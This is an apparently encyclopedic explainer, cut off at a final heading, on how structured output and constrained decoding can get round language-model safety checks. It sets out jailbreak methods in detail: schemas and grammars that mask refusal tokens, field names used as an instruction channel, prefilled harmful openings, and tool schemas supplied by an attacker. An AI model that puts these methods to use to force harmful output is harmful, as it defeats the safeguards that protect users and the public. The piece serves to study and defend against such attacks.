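# Structured output and constrained decoding as a way around language-model safety checks

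## What is structured output, and which safety checks surround it?

Structured output is text from a language model that has to follow a fixed form, such as a record with named fields, one label from a short list, or a command that another program can run. Most commercial model services let the caller attach a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the form, to the request. As the model writes, the service enforces the schema by removing, at every step, the continuations that would break the form. This technique is called constrained decoding.

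Developers wanted structured output for reliability, and it works well for that. It also affects safety, because a language model's usual protections work on ordinary text. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary sentences, and separate filters read the prompt and the answer. A schema limits which words the model can write, but it is separate from both the prompt and the answer. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a schema can lead a model to produce content it refuses to produce when asked in plain words.

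### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word such as `tru`, or a punctuation mark such as a bracket or comma. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 151,000 for Alibaba's Qwen series and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

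For the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting that makes the choice more predictable when low and more varied when high. The service draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces refusals in the same way. Safety training raises the probability of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", after a harmful request, and the model then completes the sentence from there.

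This loop doesn't guarantee that the output will follow a particular format. That hardly matters to a human reader, but it can make a program fail. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a JSON object (JSON is a common text format for exchanging data) with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. The unconstrained model writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`. The line contains the requested information, but a JSON parser will reject it because the field names and the `C` lack quotation marks and there is a stray comma at the end.

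Valid JSON can also cause errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer but receives `"two"` or `"2"`, either of which breaks the booking function.

### From schema to mask

Take a schema about as harmless as they come, with a city and a temperature:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "city": {"type": "string"},
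    "temperature": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["city", "temperature"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The service first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which strings count as valid. Leaving out optional spaces, the grammar for this schema comes to one line:

```
output ::= '{"city":' string ',"temperature":' number '}'
```

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company converts a schema into a context-free grammar, whose rules may refer to themselves. OpenAI uses this kind of grammar because simpler methods lose track of brackets in deeply nested data. Conversion typically takes under 10 seconds, and up to a minute for a complicated schema. The service stores the result so that later requests with the same schema run at normal speed.

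Generation then goes round a loop:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, exactly as it would without a schema.
2. A checker compares the text so far with the grammar and marks every token as allowed or blocked. This list is the mask.
3. The service sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the others until they again add up to 1.
4. The service draws one token from what remains, appends it, and goes back to the start, until it draws the special token that ends the text.

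In symbols, following *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), if $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$ and $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens, the service samples from

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

The bracket equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one. $Z_t$ is the share of probability the model gave to allowed tokens before the others were blocked.

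Bhat and colleagues call a piece of text viable if at least one continuation turns it into a complete, valid output. A correct checker allows a token exactly when the text stays viable with that token added. Tokens do not match the grammar's symbols one to one, since one token may hold two closing brackets and another only the first three letters of `true`. Much of the engineering in this field goes into handling that mismatch quickly.

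Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in Paris. The probabilities here are invented, but constrained decoding uses the same arithmetic. At the first step, the model gives 0.60 to `It` (the start of "It is mild today"), 0.25 to `{`, 0.05 to `{"`, and 0.10 to all other tokens combined. Only `{` and `{"` can begin a valid output, so the decoder excludes the rest and divides these two probabilities by their sum, 0.30. This gives `{` a probability of about 0.83 and `{"` about 0.17. The model can no longer give its most likely reply, but `{` is still five times as likely as `{"`.

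| Text so far | Allowed next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `It`, `The`, `Sure` |
| `{"` | `c`, `ci`, `city` | `location`, `weather` |
| `{"city":"` | almost any text | a raw line break |
| `{"city":"Paris","temperature":` | a digit, a minus sign | `about`, `unknown`, a quotation mark |
| `{"city":"Paris","temperature":18` | more digits, a decimal point, `}` | `degrees` |
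| `{"city":"Paris","temperature":18}` | the end-of-text token | everything else |

The second row shows how strong the mechanism is. The model may have rated `location` as far the better name for the field and given all the pieces of `city` a combined probability of 0.02. After rescaling, that 0.02 becomes 1. The model writes `city` whatever it would have preferred, and the word is then part of the text from which it computes everything that follows. (With a looser grammar that accepts any JSON object, as in an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), a closing brace would be possible right after the opening one. Here both fields are compulsory, so the empty object is out.)

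Inside the string, by contrast, the mask restricts almost nothing. A string field without further limits accepts `Paris`, a paragraph of prose or no characters at all. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this contrast in "free bits", which represent how much choice the grammar leaves open. Fixed text has zero free bits, while an unconstrained stretch approaches $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size per token, or about 17 for Llama 3. A single output can therefore alternate between passages where the schema fixes every character and passages that the schema leaves almost entirely to the model.

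If the schema requires a number for the temperature in Paris, the model has to write digits even when it has no information about the temperature. To let the model indicate that it doesn't know, developers must build that option into the schema, for instance by also accepting `null` (JSON's word for "no value"). OpenAI does this for missing due dates in a sample schema for meeting notes. A similar problem arises when the model should refuse a request.

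The guarantee covers the output's form and little else. OpenAI warns that a maths answer in valid JSON can still contain a wrong step. The mask also doesn't ensure that the model finishes. In *OpenAI*, a blog note on the company's launch, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI employee Ted Sanders describing models that get stuck in a loop and print technically valid output until they hit the length limit.

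Software bugs can break even the guarantee of form. According to earlier work that Bhat and colleagues review, some fast checkers let invalid output through and others block tokens that they should allow. Their own computer-checked proof, for a checker called GreatGramma, revealed a bug in the published design that could end a text partway through an element. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation of the feature, describes a smaller flaw in which the model may return a listed value with different capitalization.

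Speed used to be an obstacle too, because a naive checker has to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li and colleagues compute masks up to 30 times faster than earlier methods for JSON, and up to 700 times faster for programming-language grammars. The model can then generate output almost as fast as it would without constraints, so services have little reason to limit use of the feature.

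### Asking for a format, training for it, enforcing it

A developer can get JSON out of a model by three quite different routes, and for safety it matters which one is in use.

The oldest way to get structured output is to ask for it in the prompt, for example with "answer only in JSON". The request makes tokens that fit the format more probable, but every other token keeps some probability. Prompting can therefore reduce format errors, as Bhat and colleagues note, but it cannot rule them out. The model can also ignore the instruction and answer in a sentence, which is inconvenient for the developer but occasionally the right response.

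Before its 2024 launch, OpenAI also trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas. On the company's own benchmark, that version matched the schema in 93% of cases without the mask and 100% with it. An older GPT-4 model matched it in less than 40%.

Habits learned in training can also be unreliable. The developer Armin Ronacher reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 got about 20% of its tool calls wrong when he continued one user's session. He suspects this is a side effect of training. The errors disappeared in his runs when he turned on strict enforcement. This evidence comes from one developer's test of one session.

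Prompting and training change the probabilities of possible continuations, while masking removes some continuations entirely, a distinction that *Decode-Time Grammars* makes explicitly. However a model was trained, it cannot write a token whose probability the service has set to zero. A mask can therefore block a stray comma and, unless the provider permits it, the first word of a refusal.

In practice providers combine the three. Anthropic uses masking and also adds an extra system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to explain the expected format, so the model reads the schema as text while the decoder enforces it as a rule. The schema's wording also affects the output, because each field name comes before its value and conditions what the model writes next. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* changes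 only the name of a field, keeping the types, order and interpretation the same, and treats that name as a way of giving instructions. OpenAI advises developers to choose clear names and descriptions for important fields, which suggests that the model's output depends on them.

### Closed lists, patterns, schemas and grammars

Four kinds of constraint are in common use, and Zhang and colleagues set them out in order of what they can express.

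A closed list makes the model choose one of a few fixed strings. For example, a program that sorts customer reviews can limit the model to "positive", "negative" or "neutral", so it gets one of those words and no commentary. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. A JSON Schema describes a whole record, with its field names, types and nesting, as in the city example. It can contain closed lists and patterns for individual fields. An arbitrary context-free grammar is the most general kind and can express anything the others can. A developer can use one to confine the model to valid sums, database queries or programs in a given language.

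The options depend on the provider. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own machines, accepts all four, and vLLM's *Structured outputs* also describes an option that applies a schema only between certain tags and leaves the surrounding text free. Commercial services mostly accept a subset of JSON Schema. Anthropic, for example, rejects schemas that refer to themselves and minimum or maximum values for numbers, whereas OpenAI showcased a self-referring schema for web pages when it launched structured outputs. These limits come from the computation needed to compile grammars, not from safety concerns. Anthropic gives this reason for capping a request at 24 optional fields and stopping compilation after 180 seconds.

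### Function calls, optional and forced

Much structured output goes to a program that acts on it. In a function call, or tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments in a set format. An assistant with access to a weather service might write a call to `get_weather` with the argument `"Paris"`. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the feature as a way for models to reach outside systems and data beyond their training.

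The developer sends a list of functions, each with a description and a schema for its arguments, and the model outputs a proposed call. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* makes clear that, with ordinary function calling, the developer's own code has to execute the call because OpenAI's service does not. Some developers never run the functions they define. Willison had been defining functions only to get arguments back in the shape he wanted.

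By default, the model may answer in text, call a function or, in many systems, do both. The caller can change this with a setting usually named `tool_choice`. One value requires the model to call a particular function. Another requires it to call a function but lets it choose which one. OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service* uses this second value in a sample customer service bot. Either value produces a forced call, so the model can't answer only in text.

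Developers can force a model to make a call without enforcing the call's format, and vice versa. A strict schema, which both OpenAI and Anthropic switch on with `strict: true`, controls the form of the arguments in any call the model makes, while the forced-call setting controls whether it makes one. The two may also be implemented differently. In 2025 Anthropic forced calls without relying on a grammar. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the service wrote the beginning of the model's reply, so no explanatory text could come before the call even if the user had asked for it.

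Anthropic has since dropped forced calls on its newer models. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, a request that forces a call returns an error. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the same change for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later that month, and Fable 5.2 keeps the restriction. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* gives quality as the reason, explaining that these models always reason before they answer, and that a forced call would skip that step and lead the model to write its working into the arguments. Anthropic recommends optional calls with strict schemas instead. The change also leaves the model free to answer in words.

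### How the feature reached the large services

Masking began in open-source software. Tools such as jsonformer and the grammar feature of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, could directly restrict the choice of the next token because their users ran the model on their own machines. Customers of a closed service had no such access. In 2023 OpenAI introduced "JSON mode", which aimed to produce valid JSON but did not enforce a particular schema. Function calling made the output likely to match a schema but did not guarantee it. Willison found that both usually worked but could always fail.

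OpenAI launched schema enforcement for function calls and direct answers on August 6, 2024. Anthropic followed on November 14, 2025, with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) advertised the feature for data extraction and multi-agent systems. Anthropic ended the beta on its own service on January 29, 2026. In February, AWS's *Structured outputs now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced general availability on Amazon's cloud for the Claude 4.5 models and a selection of open models.

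OpenAI and Anthropic now offer similar features. On GPT-4o and later OpenAI models, a developer can attach a schema to a function or to the answer itself, and OpenAI recommends this over JSON mode wherever possible. Anthropic calls its two versions "strict tool use" and "JSON outputs" and allows both in one request. The grammar for a JSON answer does not apply to the reasoning before it, so a current Claude model can reason in free text before writing an answer that fits the schema.

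### One request and the checks it may meet

A travel website might have an assistant that answers visitors' questions. When a visitor types a question, the site's server sends it to a model provider with the site's standing instructions, a list of functions and a schema for the answer. There may be up to four safety checks along the way.

The input filter runs before the model writes anything. It is often a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that only sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It reads whatever its builders pass to it, normally the prompt. Since its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 has run safety classifiers on incoming requests and again during generation, according to Anthropic. Large customers can also add their own filter. Under an arrangement that Anthropic opened in August 2026, each prompt from a customer's staff is held until the customer's security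 server allows or denies it.

The next check is the model's own refusal. It draws on the most information, since the model reads the standing instructions, the conversation, the function descriptions and any part of the schema that the service puts into its context. A guard model can return "deny" through a separate channel, but the main model must write its refusal in tokens, which go through the mask like all its other output. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their services make an exception for refusals.

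The output filter checks the model's output, either piece by piece during generation or all at once afterward. Structured output is JSON, code or function arguments rather than prose, and a filter trained on conversations may classify it less accurately.

If the model's answer is a function call, a final check can be applied before the call runs. It covers the function's name and arguments, and ideally also the user's request. When the developer's own code runs the calls, as with OpenAI, this check exists only if the developer builds one. Anthropic's service for hosted agents has offered a ready-made version since September 10, 2026. According to Anthropic, its server evaluates each proposed call, then runs it, denies it or pauses for human approval.

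Few requests are subject to all four checks. Someone who runs an open model on a private machine may face only the model's own refusal, while a bank's assistant may have several filters from different suppliers. The suppliers do not necessarily coordinate, and each filter checks only part of the exchange.

### Two planes, and who can write on each

Zhang and colleagues use two terms from computer networking for these parts. The data plane is the prompt and the text of the response. The control plane is the schema, the grammar and the settings that govern the form of the response. They argue that most defences were designed for the data plane.

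As the work on field names showed, a schema is also text that influences the model, so it is not cleanly separate from the prompt. Providers nevertheless handle the two separately. Anthropic stores compiled schemas apart from messages for up to 24 hours, and tells health care customers to keep patient data out of field names, listed values and patterns because schemas do not get the same protection as prompts. OpenAI also excluded schemas from its zero-retention option at launch. These privacy rules do not show whether a provider's safety classifiers read the schema, but they make it plausible that a check written for messages would miss it.

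How much this matters depends on who can write the schema. Usually the paying developer fixes it in the program's code, so visitors to the travel site can type what they like but cannot change it. The developer may also be the one with bad intentions, and anyone with an account and a payment method can normally send a schema.

End users can sometimes write to the schema too. A data-extraction product that lets customers define their own fields puts their words into a schema, and a gateway that forwards complete requests to a model provider passes along whatever schemas its customers write. Anthropic quotes one such gateway, OpenRouter, as serving more than four million developers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave platforms and resellers a way to label each request with the end customer behind it, so that a ban can apply to that customer rather than the whole platform.

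The third candidate is the supplier of a tool. Many agents now load functions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The supplier writes each function's name, description and argument schema, and the developer may never look at them. Zhang and colleagues point out that in such systems a service component or an agent's backend often supplies the schema. An attacker who controls a tool server may find the control plane easier to reach than the user's prompt.

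### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a request built to make a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. Most known jailbreaks work on the data plane, through role play, unusual encodings or long and misleading prompts. A request that does this through the schema is also a jailbreak.

Researchers measure such methods by the attack success rate, the share of responses to a fixed set of harmful requests that a judge finds harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, another model. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, in plain words and without a schema. Six led to harmful content, an attack success rate of 1.1%. About 94% of the responses were short, nearly identical apologies, which the researchers attribute to an external filter replacing the model's own text. Another 25 were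 longer refusals, apparently from the model itself. If that reading is right, most of the protection in this test came from outside the model.

The success rate is easy to misread. A strict judge and a lenient one can give very different figures for the same responses, and a method allowed ten attempts per request will look better than one allowed a single attempt. A vague or mistaken answer also counts as a success if the judge finds it harmful enough, so a high rate does not by itself show that the model gave usable help. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the requests, the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

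## Why can a format rule stop a model from refusing?

A model's own refusal is a string of tokens, and a grammar treats it like any other string: it fits or it doesn't. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete output and $L(G)$ for the set of complete outputs that a grammar $G$ accepts. The probability of a whole output under constrained decoding is the product, over all steps, of the masked and rescaled token probabilities $q_t$ introduced earlier:

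$$P_G(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} q_t(y_t)$$

Now take a refusal $r$ that the grammar does not accept. Reading from the left, there must be a first token that rules out every valid output. For "I'm sorry" under a JSON schema, it is the very first one. The mask sets the probability of that token to zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero:

$$r \notin L(G) \;\Rightarrow\; P_G(r \mid x) = 0$$

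Once a format rule masks the tokens needed for a refusal, the model's preference for refusing no longer affects the output. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) make this argument for programming languages in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*. An English apology is generally not a valid Python program, so under a Python grammar its probability is exactly zero. More safety training of the usual kind would not help, because it would raise the probability of tokens that the mask removes anyway.

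Rescaling also hides how unlikely the allowed tokens were. If they held only 0.1% of the probability, the decoder multiplies their probabilities by a thousand, and the finished text shows no sign of this. The model also can't stop early, because the decoder blocks the end-of-text token until the output is complete. Zhang and colleagues point out that this weakens defences that train a model to break off a harmful answer, because under a grammar the attempt to stop can only make the text worse.

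### A question about a missing photo

Suppose someone asks a model whether the attached photo shows a cat, but no photo arrived. The model puts 99.5% on saying that it sees no photo, 0.4% on "yes" and 0.1% on "no". (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity "yes" and "no" are single tokens.) If the schema accepts only "yes" or "no", the decoder divides by their sum:

$$q(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.004}{0.005} = 0.80, \qquad q(\text{no}) = \frac{0.001}{0.005} = 0.20$$

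A program that reads the output now gets "yes" to a question about a photo that does not exist four times out of five. "Yes" was already four times as likely as the other allowed output before the mask was applied, but the two together had only half a per cent of the probability. The mask removed every other option, which raised "yes" to 80 per cent.

The zero-probability result doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text field, such as `{"answer": string}`. The decoder forces the brackets and the field name but lets the model write almost any text as the value, including "I don't see a photo". Only testing can show whether the model still writes that sentence, because it now follows a piece of JSON instead of opening the reply.

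The developer could also add "cannot answer" to the closed list. This helps only to the extent that the model assigns probability to that exact phrase, and a model that would normally write a sentence of explanation may assign it very little. In the table, "yes" and "no" keep their original probabilities of 0.4% and 0.1% before masking, and only the probability of "cannot answer" varies.

| What the schema accepts | "yes" | "no" | Declines to answer |
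|---|---|---|---|
| Any text (no schema) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| "yes", "no" | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| The same plus "cannot answer", which held 2% before masking | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| The same plus "cannot answer", which held 0.05% before masking | 73% | 18% | 9% |

Real models differ about as much as the last two rows do. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models harmful questions as multiple-choice tests in which all four options were harmful. Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", cut the attack success rate on the English questions from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama picked the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. The paper set the format in the prompt and used no mask, but a mask would also have blocked the refusals Llama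 wrote in its own words.

### Masking is not the same as conditioning

One might expect constrained decoding to return whatever the model would say if it had to choose among the valid outputs. In general it doesn't. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define that ideal as the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled once over the whole text:

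$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in L(G)]}{\sum_{y' \in L(G)} P(y' \mid x)}$$

To sample from $Q$ one token at a time, the decoder would have to weight each token by what is likely to come after it:

$$Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p_t(y_t)\; c(y_{\le t})$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's own probability for the token, and $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing from that point without the format rule, would produce a valid output. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 if any valid continuation exists, however improbable, and with 0 if none does.

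Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grammar for strings of five binary digits that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example for a model that assigns all strings the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17. But a masking decoder picks each first digit half the time, and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0, so it has a probability of 1/2. Park and colleagues also tested Mixtral-8x7B on this grammar with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model followed the prompt about 90% of the time without the mask and about 30% of the time with it.

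The distortion can make a refusal more or less likely. In the missing-photo example, suppose the schema accepts "yes", "no" and one fixed sentence, "I see no photo." Suppose also that all the model's natural refusals begin with "I", but only 0.1% of its replies are exactly that sentence. Conditioning compares the probabilities of complete outputs, 0.1% for the sentence against 0.4% and 0.1% for the other two answers, so the model declines one time in six. Masking compares first tokens. "I" has a probability of 99.5%, and once the decoder has drawn it, only the rest of the fixed sentence is allowed, so the model declines 99.5% of the time. Masking makes a permitted refusal less likely when a competing answer starts with a probable token but would rarely have ended in a valid form, as with 00000.

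Exact conditioning still rules out a refusal that the grammar excludes, though. $Q$ is also zero outside the grammar, and in the yes-or-no version of the photo question it gives the same 80% and 20%. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact computation generally impractical, and according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the approximation that Park and colleagues proposed can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues train a small correction model instead. Averaged over their grammars, the fuller versions bring the output four to five times closer to the ideal than masking does, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and take at most a quarter longer. The correction reweights only tokens that the mask already allows. All this work aims at better output, and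 it would help a developer who adopts it for safety only if the schema already allows a refusal.

### From a missing refusal to a harmful answer

The arithmetic explains why a refusal disappears but not why harmful content replaces it, since a model that cannot apologise could still write nonsense, an empty string or something harmless. Researchers offer three mutually compatible explanations: the refusal is unavailable, the format is unlike the examples used in safety training, or the schema fixes the opening of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect.

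How much the lack of a valid refusal explains depends on what else the grammar allows. If it allows only a closed list of harmful options, every valid output is harmful and no further explanation is needed. A Python grammar allows an unlimited number of harmless programs, yet Zhang, Lu and Li found that ordinary code grammars raised attack success rates by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models. In a free-text field, the model can still write a refusal. In these last two cases, something about the model's training must be part of the explanation.

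### Formats outside the safety training

Zhang, Lu and Li attribute their result to safety training that is almost entirely in natural language, which teaches the model to refuse in English sentences but not what a safe answer looks like in code. The best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from experiments without a mask, where the model can refuse at any point.

Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice test is one of them. They gave 14 models 300 human-written questions, first as open questions and then in increasingly explicit choice formats. A bare option letter did not count as a successful attack. On the Chinese version, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 31.0% when the prompt told it to pick an option and explain why, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed much lower, at 1.7% and 5.7%. In a small follow-up, the researchers trained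 Llama-3.1-8B on 210 refusals in the multiple-choice format, mixed with 210 harmless questions. Its attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions dropped from 65.0% to 0.0%, which is consistent with a gap in the training data being the cause.

Even here, much of the damage came from harmful material in the options, not from the format alone. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the options with harmless ones. In the four models they checked, the rate of seriously harmful answers fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%, though the models followed the test format in both versions.

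In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how schemas affect the internal activations of three small open models. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and can be used to switch refusals on or off. Pan and colleagues scored requests along this direction and measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1-8B, this measure fell from 0.927 in ordinary chat to 0.740 with a full agent prompt, which included function descriptions in schema form. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%.

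The researchers then varied the ingredients:

- A chat prompt padded with harmless text to the same length scored 0.916, so length was not the cause.
- Function descriptions with the same meaning, rewritten as plain text without JSON syntax, brought the score back up to 0.885.
- Schemas with made-up words in place of the real names and descriptions scored 0.776, hardly better than the originals.

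Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. In Llama, pushing the activations in the opposite direction to the change that schemas cause moved the model's behaviour back towards refusing, which suggests that the internal change helps cause the drop in refusals. Pan and colleagues suspect that training in tool use is responsible, because it repeatedly pairs schemas with taking action. If they are right, the format is familiar to the model, which has seen many schemas, nearly always where the right response was to do the task.

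These results may not hold for enforced schemas. *The Format Tax* (2026), which measures accuracy and not safety, reports that GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when a grammar enforced XML, a markup format, but stayed near its normal level when the prompt only asked for XML. Under the grammar, the model skipped the calculation and wrote placeholder answers. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Enforcing a format can therefore change a model's behaviour in ways that asking for it does not, and the effect varies between models.

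### Safety training and the first few tokens

The third explanation starts from the observation that models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two safety-trained models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

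Refusals depend mostly on these stock phrases. Qi and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which have had no safety training, the words "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of the answer. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model already tends to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching the model little more than to begin with an apology. The KL divergence between the trained and base models suggests that this is what happens, since it is high at the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that.

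A simple factorisation shows why this is fragile. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \cdot P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first token has probability 0, but the rest of the answer still has probability 1 given that token. If a schema forces the answer to start with that token, the model is as likely to complete the answer as it was before training.

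Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of harmful answers and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40. They then trained the model further on ordinary harmless instructions and 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully but turns into a refusal. This lowered the success rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. General quality also fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

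Ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, partly because nobody writes examples of people refusing halfway through a harmful answer. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once an apology is under way, the base model predicts its next words well, so $p$ is high and training changes little. Their theorem assumes $p is close to 1$, but in the two Llama models they measured it settles at around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to how training is set up, arguing that the learning signal weakens at later positions whichever of the usual methods a developer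 uses.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is not the right measure. In their experiments, a harmful continuation could take over well into an answer, even after a long refusal, because models tend to continue whatever the latest text has begun. This matters for schemas because they can insert fixed text between fields as easily as at the start.

The problem persists in models newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and proposes an assessment phase in which the model decides whether to comply before it begins the reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that supplied openings still work on all the major open-weight model families they tested, although some reasoning models resist the generic ones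 better. But the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes models more robust to supplied openings, and it suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, although this distinction doesn't appear in the text by itself.

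Qi and colleagues supplied openings taken from harmful answers, but a schema such as `{"answer": string}` supplies only a bracket and a field name, which don't commit the model to any particular answer. A figure like 42% is therefore weak evidence about such a schema, though it is much more relevant to one that also dictates content.

### Token probabilities in one model

To track the change from refusal to harmful output, Zhang and colleagues examined the probabilities that one model, phi-3.5-moe, gave to tokens in five-token sequences. They labelled the tokens as refusing, safe or harmful. With a plain harmful prompt, the model refused with a probability near 100%, and an affirmative opening made almost no difference. The probability of refusal fell by about half at the step that introduced a JSON format. When the schema also dictated content, direct refusals disappeared, but safe tokens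 remained highly probable. Harmful tokens became the most likely outcome only after further changes to the model's instructions and context.

Refusals fell by half at the JSON step. If the format had made refusal impossible, the probability of refusal would have been zero, so that cannot explain the drop. The study does not isolate the cause. JSON puts the answer in an unfamiliar format and also displaces its usual first tokens, and either change could explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also call their steps progressive, so the JSON step may include the affirmative opening from the step before, and the result does not show that JSON alone halves refusals. The weak effect of the affirmative opening counts against the view that the first few tokens decide everything, at least in this model.

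Five tokens from one model are not enough to show why a format rule can stop a model from refusing. A cleaner experiment would keep the request fixed and compare JSON requested in the prompt with JSON enforced by a mask, each with and without a valid way to refuse. It would also need a control in which the answer opens with equally long and neutral prose.

### Is this just prefilling?

Supplying the start of a model's answer, as Qi and colleagues did, is known as prefilling. It looks a lot like what a schema does, and for fixed text the two are the same operation. Where the grammar allows only one token $s_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, $Z_t$, equals $p_t(s_t)$, and so $q_t(s_t) = 1$. After $k$ such steps, the model continues from

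$$p(\,\cdot \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

which is exactly the distribution after prefilling $s_1, \dots, s_k$ (as long as both methods split the text into the same tokens). Anthropic's forced calls of 2025 were prefilling in this sense.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack resembles prefilling but present it as a new class, because a grammar can control much more of the output than a short prefix and can do so through a commercial service, without access to the model itself. The distinction is partly fair. After a prefix ends, the model may write anything, including "I can't continue with this," whereas a grammar can fix more text further on, restrict a later field to a list, and keep the end-of-text token blocked. The code grammars that Zhang, Lu and Li tested differ even more from prefilling, since they are standard grammars that supply no harmful text and only exclude output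 that doesn't fit them.

So "prefilling" is a good description of schemas that dictate some content and leave the rest open, but a poor one of closed lists and code grammars. This matters for defence. Qi and colleagues cut the success rate of prefilling to below 5% with deeper training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a bad start. The model can still do that if the grammar has a free-text field, but not if the grammar allows no valid refusal.

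### Reasoning first, format afterwards

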